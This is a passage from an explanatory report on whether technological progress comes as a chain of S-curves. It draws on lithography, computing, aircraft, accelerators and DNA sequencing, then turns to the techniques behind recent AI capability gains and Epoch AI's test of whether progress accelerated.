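The formula was right, but the experts had mistaken the lenses, resists and working practices of their day for permanent limits, and their estimate was wrong by a factor of six even with the wavelength unchanged. By 1994 they had moved the limit to about 0.20 micrometres and expected a successor to optical lithography within three or four years. This was wrong too. SemiWiki describes optical lithography still in use for the 14-nanometre generation of chips, although by then such figures were generation names and not actual line widths.

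In a chain of S-curves, each technology's ceiling L depends on the materials and skills around it, so L can rise if these improve after forecasters have drawn the curve.

### Why some successors take over in three years and others never do

Adner and Kapoor asked why some new lithography machines took over quickly and others didn't. They studied all ten commercial launches of a new generation between 1972 and 2009, interviewed 32 experts, and measured the time from a machine's first sale to the year it outsold the previously dominant type. Every new machine could print finer lines than its predecessor from the start, so a simple S-curve model would predict that all of them would take over quickly.

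Their explanation combines two factors. One is whether the new machine needs complements that don't exist yet, in this case compatible masks and resists. The other is how much room the old machine has to improve.

| Missing complements for the new technology | Room to improve the old one | New technologies | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Little | Proximity, projection, G-line, 193 nm immersion | 3 years on average |
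| Few | Much | I-line | 7 years |
| Many | Little | Electron beam, X-ray | Never |
| Many | Much | 248 nm, 193 nm, 157 nm | Over 11 years on average; 157 nm never did |

(G-line and I-line machines use different wavelengths of light from mercury lamps. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer.)

The 248-nanometre machines went on sale in 1988, but chemists had not yet developed a resist that reacted strongly enough to the weaker light without blurring the pattern. Conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales rose rapidly as the number of papers fell. Meanwhile, a new kind of mask improved the resolution of the older I-line machines from 500 to 350 nanometres, so the 248-nanometre machines had to compete with a better rival and took 11 years to lead the market. Work on a new technology can also directly improve the one it is meant to replace. Research into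 calcium fluoride lenses for the 157-nanometre machines, which were never widely adopted, produced better lenses for the existing 193-nanometre machines.

Adner and Kapoor's framework describes what happened well, but ten cases from one industry are only modest evidence of what causes it. They measured the old technology's room for improvement by how much it actually improved after the new one arrived. A slow takeover gives engineers more time to improve the old machines, so it may have caused some of that improvement. They rated projection machines as having few missing complements, but Semiconductor Digest reports that mask makers had to refine their production processes significantly to supply them. They also predicted that where complements were missing and the old technology had little room to improve, the new one would take over quickly once its problems were solved. This prediction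 went untested for electron beams and X-rays because G-line machines replaced projection first.

Even so, the cases help to explain how chips kept improving through so many delays. In the previous section's tenfold chain, growth slowed sharply when a successor came a year late, because the old curve had already flattened. In lithography, the old technology often kept improving until the new one was ready, partly because firms paid for the extra improvement.

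### The cost of keeping the sequence going

Doubling the density of chips every two years corresponds to steady growth of about 35% a year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that sustaining this rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They count researchers as the number of highly skilled workers that research spending could have hired. Research productivity, which they define as growth per researcher, has therefore fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. In the earlier working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) put the average decline at about 6.8% a year. At the latest level of productivity, employing only as many researchers as in the early 1970s would increase density by about 2% a year, and doubling it would take about 36 years.

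Moving to new technologies, as from steam to electric power and then to semiconductors, has not removed the need for ever more research, at least when measured by productivity growth across the whole US economy. This broad measure includes gains from new products as well as from better old ones. The working paper finds that since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

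*Must-Read*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, replies that none of this is surprising. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. It argues that one more doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the original one did, so there is no reason to expect it to take the same number of people. Even if the number of researchers has grown 25-fold, the figure the commentary uses instead of 18, each researcher adds more than a million times as much density in absolute terms as a predecessor did.

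Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in what counts as a unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues chose proportional gains, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. That question is the relevant one here because a chain of S-curves is supposed to explain exponential growth. The blog Nintil makes a similar distinction, describing the study as an examination of how much improvement costs, given that technologies are improving as usual. It also points to a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that extends the method beyond the United States.

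The 18-fold figure depends on how progress is measured, and perhaps on how fast research grew. Chip companies also pay researchers to reduce power use and design new products, and a measure based on density doesn't count that work. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen so fast in semiconductors because research grew so fast and used up the easier ideas sooner. If so, slower growth in research would slow progress but also make productivity fall more gradually.

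### Could any evidence count against the model?

Critics can object that a chain of S-curves is compatible with any outcome and so doesn't explain the one that occurred. Each logistic curve has three adjustable numbers, so ten curves have thirty, which is enough to fit almost any rising trend. Defenders of the account can also say that a new curve has begun if growth continues, or that the next curve is late if growth stops.

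The number of curves also depends on how one divides up a technology. Henderson treats optical lithography as a single technology, whereas Adner and Kapoor divide it into eight generations. Henderson points out that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians could have explained the change as optical lithography reaching the limit set by its wavelength. That explanation would have looked convincing, even though the supposed limit was wrong by a factor of six.

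Forecasts are a better test, and lithography has a long record of them. Optics & Photonics News' *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* quotes an expert who wrote in early 2002 that the 45-nanometre generation would need a successor, such as extreme ultraviolet light, unless an invention significantly changed optical lithography. In late 2002 the journalist Hank Hogan reported that the industry expected state-of-the-art machines to use extreme ultraviolet light by the end of the decade. In April 2014 EEJournal described the technology as "still not here" and expected chipmakers to use it, if it came, only for the few layers that most needed it.

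| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1980 | Optical lithography stops at 1.44 µm, and X-rays or electron beams replace it by 1990 | Neither replaced it |
| 1991 | 248 nm machines stop at 250 nm | They reached 130 nm in 2001 |
| 1994 | Optical lithography stops near 200 nm and gives way within four years | It was still in use at 130 nm in 2001 |
| Early 2002 | The 45 nm generation needs a successor, unless optical methods change significantly | Optical lithography crossed the 45 nm threshold |
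| Late 2002 | Leading machines use extreme ultraviolet light by 2010 | The technology was not ready in 2014 |

Four of the five forecasts were clearly wrong about a ceiling or a date. The early 2002 forecast may have been right, because immersion machines, which arrived in 2005, were arguably the kind of invention it made an exception for. But that exception was so broad that it is hard to say what would have proved the forecast wrong.

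This record counts heavily against the version of the model in which each technology has a known ceiling and its successor arrives on schedule. Extending the trend towards finer lines would have given better forecasts. That somewhat supports the envelope forecasters, though lithography is a favourable case for them, since people study it largely because its progress lasted so long.

To make the model testable, a forecaster has to specify in advance the measure of performance, the ceiling of the current technology, its successor, and the date by which the successor should take over. The forecaster also needs a rule for what counts as a new technology. Lithographers, for example, count a new generation whenever the wavelength or the basic design of the machine changes. The model then fails if performance flattens before the successor is ready, or if the old technology passes its predicted ceiling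 without a change that counts as a new technology.

Adner and Kapoor's framework also allows a more limited forecast, of when a technology will not take over. Their example is cars powered by hydrogen fuel cells. If a network of hydrogen stations will take decades to build, it hardly matters whether engineers need four years or eight to perfect the cells. Forecasters can check the state of a missing complement, such as the stations, today without knowing where any S-curve will level off.

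## Which technologies kept growing exponentially, and which stopped?

The amount of computing that a dollar buys has grown roughly exponentially for more than a century. The top speed of aircraft and the energy of particle beams also climbed rapidly for decades, then slowed or stopped. Even within computing, some measures flattened while others kept rising. Physical limits explain some of these stops, but in other cases engineers knew how to take the next step and nobody would pay for it.

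### Kurzweil's five technologies

Kurzweil's main evidence for chained S-curves is a sequence of five computing technologies. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that whenever one of them "ran out of steam another took over." The first was electromechanical calculators, such as the punched-card machines of the 1890 US census. Relay-based computers replaced them in the early 1940s, and vacuum tubes replaced relays by the early 1950s. Engineers shrank the tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, then switched to transistors. The fifth technology is the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip.

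The list could have started earlier. According to *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing*, Thomas de Colmar patented the arithmometer in 1820. It was the first calculator to sell in large numbers, and it could add, subtract, multiply and divide.

A bigger problem is that five technologies explain only a small part of the growth. By Kurzweil's doubling times, computing speed per dollar doubled about 21 times between 1910 and 1966, and another 35 times by 2001. More than 60% of the doublings came after 1966, when integrated circuits were replacing separate transistors. If S-curves explain this growth, most of those curves must lie within the history of the integrated circuit.

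Other estimates show slower and less regular growth. In a 2008 analysis summarized in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, or doubled about every 20 months. Arithmetic operations per dollar took 7.7 years to rise tenfold. Growth in instructions per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to a tenfold rise every 3.5 years. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined six long historical series in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011) and concluded that growth had been faster than exponential. The long-run acceleration Kurzweil describes therefore has some independent support, but his steady annual doubling after 1966 does not fit Sandberg and Bostrom's data.

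### Tuomi's criticism

A more basic objection is that transistor counts never grew at a steady exponential rate. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, checked the popular claim that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. At that rate, a chip would have had about 1.5 billion by 2000, but the Pentium 4 of that year had 42 million.

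Doubling every two years fits those two dates much better, but the rate varied widely in between. Tuomi found that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, every 33 months after the introduction of the 80386 family, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Counts then jumped, partly because Intel began to put more memory on the processor chip. A Celeron introduced in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a few months later had 19 million, with the extra transistors used for memory.

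Tuomi also argues that the choice of dates can make an irregular trend look steady. Manufacturers first sold 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, but shipments peaked in about 1983, so either year would be a reasonable date for them on a chart. Most charts of Moore's law don't include their rule for dating chips.

Tuomi also disputes the common view that Moore's own 1965 forecast was a success. In 1975 Moore reported that chips had become about 20 times larger since 1959 and components about 32 times denser, which together account for a 640-fold increase in components per chip. To reach his forecast of about 65,000 components, Moore attributed another factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". But his example chip stored only 16,384 bits and appears on his own chart at roughly 32,000 components, which would reduce that factor to 50.

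Moore forecast slower growth because he thought that engineers had nearly exhausted this kind of cleverness. Without it, the number of components would have doubled about every 21 months, close to the two years he predicted. Growth was a product of separate improvements, and it slowed when one of them ran out.

Kurzweil replied to Tuomi by comparing two computers. The one he had used at MIT in 1967 cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. The one he had recently bought cost $2,000 and ran a billion. Rieber quotes him in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* as saying that neither machine could have existed if Tuomi were right. If the MIT machine cost $4 million and he bought the new one in 2003, computing per dollar grew 8 million-fold, doubling about every 19 months.

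This shows that progress was enormous, which Tuomi had not denied. Two points give an average growth rate but can't show whether the rate was constant. Rieber concludes that Tuomi was using "exponential" in its strict sense and Kurzweil in a very loose one.

Tuomi's evidence counts more against Moore's law than against the idea of chained S-curves. If each new technology has its own S-curve, the growth rate should rise and fall unless the curves overlap heavily.

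### Six waves in Intel's chips

In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) looked for these rises and falls in data on early integrated circuits from Fairchild, where Moore worked before co-founding Intel, and on Intel's processors up to 2013. They measured density in transistors per square millimetre, rather than transistors per chip, because chip area was also doubling every 8.3 years. For each year between 1959 and 2013, they used only the densest chip.

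They fitted three models to these data. The simplest was exponential growth with one change of rate, which gave doubling times of 17 months until the early 1970s and 33 months afterwards. Another added two logistic curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008 and rise times of 9.5 years. The most complex used six waves:

| Midpoint | Rise time, years | Ceiling, transistors per mm² | Multiple of previous ceiling |
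|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | 19 |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | 8 |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | 11 |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 | 22 |
| 2008 | 9.5 | About 9 million | 13 |

(Burg and Ausubel print the last ceiling as 10^9.95, but their margin of error, 10^6.9 to 10^7.0, shows that they mean about 10^6.95.)

They compared the models with the corrected Akaike criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The exponential model scored −26, the two-wave model −40 and the six-wave model −46. On the usual interpretation, the 6-point difference between the last two favours the six-wave model by about 20 to 1.

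Burg and Ausubel summarize the pattern as at least tenfold growth within about six years, followed by at least three years of negligible growth. We can check this with the formulas from earlier in the report. The waves' midpoints are 8.4 years apart on average and the typical rise time is six years, so the rise time is about 0.71 times the spacing. If the waves multiplied one another at equal intervals, growth would vary between 0.52 and 1.56 times its average. Burg and Ausubel's waves add instead, and each ceiling is about 14 times higher than the last. For evenly spaced waves of that kind, growth would vary only between 0.63 and 1.38 times its average. It would slow noticeably between waves but not come close to stopping.

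The real waves were less regular. The sum of the six fitted curves, each with its own dates, has only one near-stall, around 1984, when density grew by about 9% a year, compared with an average of 37%. This was in the longest gap, the eleven years between the wave midpoints in 1980 and 1991. In the other gaps, growth stayed above 20% a year. The fitted curves therefore don't support the claim that every wave ended in several flat years.

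Some of the flatness may also come from the method. The algorithm that located the waves searched for rapid growth followed by several nearly flat years, and Burg and Ausubel set it to prefer flat stretches. Data on each year's densest chip also flatten whenever a company goes a few years without introducing a new manufacturing process. The causes Burg and Ausubel suggest for some waves are tentative. They link one wave to the launch of the 80486 processor, which is a product and not a new way of making chips.

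The last ceiling is a clearer test of the model. Burg and Ausubel wrote that density had slowed to linear growth and might level off for good after one or two more waves. But their data came almost entirely from Intel. In 2020 Apple introduced the M1, a processor made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, with 16 billion transistors on about 120 square millimetres. That is about 130 million per square millimetre, or 15 times the last ceiling in the table. If density had kept growing at its average rate from the 2008 midpoint, it would have reached about 190 million by 2020. Laptop and desktop chips aren't perfectly comparable, but Intel seems to have slowed down much more than the industry did. To trace an envelope, forecasters need data on the best product from any firm.

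### A test on 25 technologies

Computer chips are an unusually successful case. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) studied a wider range of 25 technologies in six markets, with about 32 years of data on each on average. They compared nine models, including exponential growth, three kinds of S-curve and their own model, Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat for an irregular length of time and then jumps by an irregular amount. They tested the models on years and technologies they hadn't used to fit them.

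The Step And Wait model predicted better than the traditional S-curves. Neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, its equivalent for magnetic storage, held across markets, or even for every technology within a single market. The popular versions of Moore's law also differ too much to be useful for planning. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months multiplies performance by about 100, but doubling every year multiplies it by more than 1,000.

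Sood and colleagues also found that technologies with longer average waits between improvements tended to make larger jumps. This would help keep long-run growth steady, because the larger jumps would partly make up for the longer waits. But as the number of competing technologies rose, each improved in smaller steps and after longer waits. One explanation they propose is that the technologies have to share limited money and researchers.

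These results are evidence against smooth S-curves for individual technologies, but not necessarily against a chain, because irregular steps can still average out to exponential growth. Some of the flat stretches may also come from recording only the best performance so far, which stays flat until somebody beats it, even if engineers are making steady progress in the laboratory.

### Clock speed and computer memory

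Kurzweil gave a simple explanation for why computing power doubled every year. Every two years, chipmakers put twice as many transistors on a chip and the transistors ran twice as fast, so the chip's power quadrupled. On a logarithmic scale, half of that growth came from speed.

That half then disappeared. Clock speed doubled roughly every 2.3 years between 1981 and 2001, when the fastest desktop processors reached 2 billion steps per second. At that rate it would have reached about 600 billion by 2020, but the fastest ordinary desktop processors ran at only about 5 billion. Rieber reports that clock speed left its exponential trend in 2004 as chips became harder to keep cool, while the number of transistors per chip kept rising. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil extended the clock-speed trend to 2016 based on the industry's 2002 roadmap, but actual speeds fell far short even though the whole industry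 shared that target.

Memory slowed more gradually. For about twenty years, manufacturers of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled the capacity of their chips every three years, or 59% a year. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, or 41% a year, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once, or 19% a year. Rieber cites a computer architecture textbook that attributes the slowdown to the difficulty of manufacturing the chips.

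The cost of hard-disk storage fell exponentially for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed comparatively flat. Rieber tentatively attributes the slowdown to the floods. But the loss of factories explains a temporary shortage better than a lasting slowdown, so there were probably other causes too.

Despite this, computations per dollar were still growing exponentially in Rieber's data, partly because manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip.

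### The airspeed record

The official airspeed record rose from 41 kilometres per hour in 1906 to 755 in 1939, doubling about every eight years. The 1939 aircraft had a propeller, and propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound. Jet engines removed that limit. A British jet reached 976 kilometres per hour in 1945, another reached 1,822 in 1956, and the American SR-71 reached 3,530 in July 1976. The switch from propellers to jets looks like a typical succession of S-curves, but the record doubled only about every 17 years between 1939 and 1976.

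No crewed jet has officially beaten the SR-71's speed record in the fifty years since it was set. A pilot had already flown the rocket-powered X-15 faster, at 7,274 kilometres per hour, in 1967. But the X-15 had to be carried into the air by a bomber, and its fuel lasted only a minute or two, so it was no basis for a practical aircraft. The air also heats an aircraft severely at such speeds, which makes the aircraft expensive to build and maintain.

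Aircraft speeds stopped rising well before they reached a physical limit, because physics made each increase more expensive and nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for it. Satellites took over much of the SR-71's reconnaissance work. Only two airlines, British Airways and Air France, operated Concorde, which flew at about twice the speed of sound, and they retired it in 2003 without a replacement.

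### Particle accelerators

Accelerators were the clean example of an envelope in the first section. Whether their exponential growth continued depends on what the chart measures. Early machines fired particles at a stationary target, so much of the energy went into pushing the wreckage forwards. Colliders fire two beams at each other, and all of the energy is available to create new particles. To put both kinds of machine on one chart, physicists work out how much energy a single beam would need to produce the same collision with a stationary target. For two equal proton beams,

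equivalent energy = 2E²/mc²

where E is the energy of each beam and mc² is the energy contained in a proton's mass, about 0.94 billion electron volts (GeV). Because E is squared, doubling the energy of the beams quadruples the equivalent energy.

| Year | Machine | Energy per beam, GeV | Equivalent energy, GeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Cockcroft and Walton's accelerator | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1954 | Bevatron | 6 | 6 |
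| 1987 | Tevatron | 900 | 1.7 million |
| 2022 | Large Hadron Collider | 6,800 | 99 million |

Between 1932 and 1954, beam energy and equivalent energy both rose tenfold about every six years. From 1954 to 1987, beam energy took 15 years to rise tenfold, but equivalent energy still took only six. The invention of colliders therefore kept the old trend going for another three decades, but only for equivalent energy. After 1987, growth slowed on both measures, and a tenfold increase took 40 years for beam energy and 20 years for equivalent energy.

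Accelerator energies fell behind their exponential trend mainly because of cost. Magnets bend the particles around a ring, and with magnets of a given strength, ten times the energy requires a ring ten times as large. The United States began building the Superconducting Super Collider, with a ring about 87 kilometres long and beams of 20,000 GeV. Its equivalent energy would have been about 850 million GeV, enough to keep to the old trend if the machine had started by about 2003. Physicists knew how to build it, but Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after its estimated cost had risen to more than $10 billion.

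### DNA sequencing

The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster after a much better method arrived. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $7 million in October 2007, halving every 20 months. Around January 2008 the large sequencing centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. The cost then halved every five months, falling below $8,000 by October 2011.

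The faster trend did not last. The cost then halved only every 33 months, reaching about $525 in May 2022. If the faster trend had continued from 2011, a genome would have cost less than a cent by 2022. If the original trend had continued from 2001, it would have cost about $14,000, so the new method still made sequencing about 27 times cheaper than the old trend implied. The new method produced a large, lasting one-off gain, but costs ended up falling more slowly than before it arrived. On a logarithmic chart, this is an S-curve, with slow improvement, then fast, then slow again.

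### Why growth stopped

| Measure | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Nearly flat since the early 2000s | Heat |
| DRAM capacity | Slower growth from 1998, and again from 2006 | Difficulty of manufacturing |
| Airspeed | No new record since 1976 | No buyer for faster aircraft |
| Accelerator energy | Much slower growth after 1987 | Cost of larger rings |
| Cost of sequencing a genome | Fell very fast from 2008 to 2011, then slowly | The new method matured |

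These causes overlap. Heat limits clock speed in practice because better cooling costs more than most customers will pay. Enthusiasts who cool chips with liquid nitrogen run them much faster than normal. For accelerators and aircraft too, physics determined how quickly costs rose, and growth stopped when buyers would no longer pay. A technology can therefore stall far below its physical limit, so a forecaster who knows only the physics will expect growth to last too long.

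A lack of buyers nearly held back computer chips too. Moore later recalled that between 1965 and 1968 the industry could make more complex chips than it could find uses for, because most complex designs suited only one customer. Calculators and memory chips solved the problem, since manufacturers could sell huge numbers of a single design. Tuomi argues that for decades afterwards the industry was in the unusual position of being able to act as if demand were unlimited. This would help explain why exponential growth lasted longer in chips than in aircraft, although it's hard to separate the effect of demand from that of chips being easier to improve.

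Changing the measure can also make a trend appear to continue. After clock speed flattened, people who wanted to show exponential growth could chart computations per dollar instead. Physicists could chart equivalent energy instead of beam energy. Both changes are reasonable, because users care about total computing and physicists care about what a collision can produce. But if we always switch to whichever measure is still growing, we will never see a trend end.

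### A biased sample

We can't use the cases in this section to estimate how often exponential growth stops. Writers discuss computing, accelerators and DNA sequencing because these technologies improved so much, and hardly anyone charts technologies that improved for five years and then stalled. Sood and colleagues' 25 technologies are a better sample, but they too were successful enough for people to record their performance for decades.

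Looking only at technologies that are still growing exponentially can make their growth seem more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 technologies start out growing exponentially, and each has a 20% chance of stalling in any given decade. After fifty years, about 33 are still growing. Anyone who studies only those 33 will see five unbroken decades of growth and may conclude that it is very reliable, but about seven of them will stall in the next ten years.

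The technologies that stalled are also a biased sample. Clock speed and airspeed are famous because their growth ended abruptly, while DRAM's gradual slowdown gets less attention. To estimate the real risk of stalling, researchers would have to choose technologies and measures early in their development and follow all of them, including those that nobody found interesting later.

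## Which successive S-curves have carried AI progress?

Developers of language models have relied on four main techniques since 2018: larger pre-training runs, training on human feedback, reasoning, and reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools. The clearest change in pace came in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived and scores in mathematics and programming began to rise two to three times faster. It is hard to tell whether AI progress is a chain of S-curves, because computing power was also growing several-fold a year while all four techniques were in use.

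### Larger pre-training runs

In pre-training, a model works through an enormous collection of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Developers usually increase parameters and tokens together, so a run with 100 times more computation needs about ten times as much text.

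Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times more pre-training computation. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that training computation grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about 3.3 years.

By November 2025 Ord considered pre-training scaling to have stalled. The supply of good text is probably the hardest limit, since two more such steps would need 100 times as much. But a curve that stalls for lack of input hasn't necessarily reached its ceiling. OpenAI credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" in *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model. It didn't say how much each contributed, so we can tell only that OpenAI still considers pre-training worth the money.

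### Training on human feedback

After pre-training alone, a language model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. To fix this, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model to predict which one people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. They scale this method by collecting more human judgements.

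The gain from human feedback depends on the measure. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But in OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of exams before this training and 74.0% afterwards. Human feedback made models far more useful without adding much to their knowledge, so it barely appears on a chart of capability.

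It is limited by the cost of human judgement and the skill of the judges, who can't reliably compare answers they don't understand. Developers still use it, but as a finishing step.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning training replaces the human judge with an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each answer with the correct one, and the training strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts. The model also works at length before answering, so developers can scale both the computation for this training and the amount used for each answer.

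OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 far outperformed its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on science and math questions without much more training compute.

Ord separates the two inputs by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. At the same answer length, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of answers about 30 times longer.

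He also estimates how the two inputs compare in raising scores. On many tests, 100 times more computation at answer time raises a model's score from about 20% to 80%. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore raises scores about as much as a threefold increase in answer length.

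Reinforcement learning needs so much computation because it gives the model so little feedback. According to Epoch AI's figures, Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning, a small model, for 90 rounds, with eight attempts at each of 64 problems per round, or 46,080 attempts in total. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, the model wrote about 460 million tokens but got right-or-wrong feedback only 46,080 times. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on its prediction of every token.

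Developers accepted this inefficiency because their spending on reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, at about $1 million, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pre-training one model. The table shows why this phase had to end. Ord estimates that each row brings the same gain as the one before.

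| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training computation (pre-training = 1) | Increase in the total over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

### Long tasks with tools

Developers then applied the same kind of training to longer jobs, in which the model runs programs, searches the web or operates a computer. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* attributes the ability to use tools over many steps to reasoning, which lets a model plan and stay coherent for longer. For this training, developers increase the number, variety and length of the practice tasks.

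The gains have continued through 2026, at least in the companies' own tests. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), citing Anthropic's table, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of software engineering, compared with 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

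Long tasks make the shortage of feedback worse. If an attempt is ten times longer and still ends in a single verdict, each verdict requires ten times as much computation. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding intermediate steps, but somebody has to decide which steps to reward. They also need thousands of tasks whose results a program can check. A program can easily check whether code passes a test, but checking whether a business plan is good is very hard.

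Tool use could count as a fourth curve or as the later part of the third, depending on the definition. The training method is the same and only the tasks have changed, so under a rule like the one lithographers use to count generations, reasoning and tool use would be one technology.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

If reasoning was a new S-curve, progress should have changed speed when it arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs. Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. In the formulas, t is time and the other letters are fitted constants.

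| Candidate | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant speed |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One speed for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with at most one bend | Speed may change once, at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
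| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Constant percentage acceleration |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI compared the candidates by cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early data only, measured how far the curve's predictions were from the later results, then added one more observation and repeated. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

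Epoch AI also prepared four versions of the data, and the broad conclusions were the same in all of them. One version included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, and one of these filled the gaps between releases with a straight line so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. Epoch AI also dropped individual observations or blocks of days to see whether a different candidate would win.

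The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted them best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line best predicted scores on WeirdML.

We would expect a new technique to produce a jump followed by a steeper line. If developers had only got better at the old technique, models without reasoning should have improved faster too. But the result has several weaknesses. Epoch AI drew up its candidates in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had succeeded, so it chose the split with hindsight. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures. Longer answers and heavier reinforcement learning also arrived within the same few months, so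 the data can't show which of these changes mattered most. None of the eight candidates has a ceiling, so the study can detect the start of a new S-curve but can't predict where it will level off.

### Only mathematics and programming?

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers, and laboratories have deliberately worked on both. Progress may not have accelerated in areas such as writing or legal judgement, where programs can't easily check the answers.

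WeirdML complicates this explanation because it is also a programming test, yet Epoch AI found no acceleration on it. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress didn't speed up because recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the acceleration doesn't extend to all programming and depends on letting the model test its work and try again. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change.

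There is some evidence of broader gains. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% between January and October 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, the best score rose from about 75% to 85%. These tests cover much more than mathematics, but their questions have known correct answers, so they don't measure how much models have improved at work whose quality people dispute.

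### The ECI from 2024 to late 2026

AI models tend to reach the maximum score on a benchmark, or standard test, within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. To place all benchmarks on the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each one, which predicts a model's score from its level on the index. Easy benchmarks cover the low end of the scale and hard ones the high end. The index is thus an envelope of many S-curves, but each curve describes scores on a test rather than the progress of a technology.

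This also gives a straight line on the ECI a more concrete meaning. In Epoch AI's similar model for mathematics questions, the probability of a correct answer is

p = s(a(θ − b))

where s is the logistic function, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. With one more unit of ability it succeeds 73% of the time, and with two more, 88%. Rearranging the formula gives

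p/(1 − p) = e^(a(θ − b))

The left side is the odds of success, so each unit of ability multiplies the odds by the same factor. When ability rises linearly, the odds of success on any given question grow exponentially.

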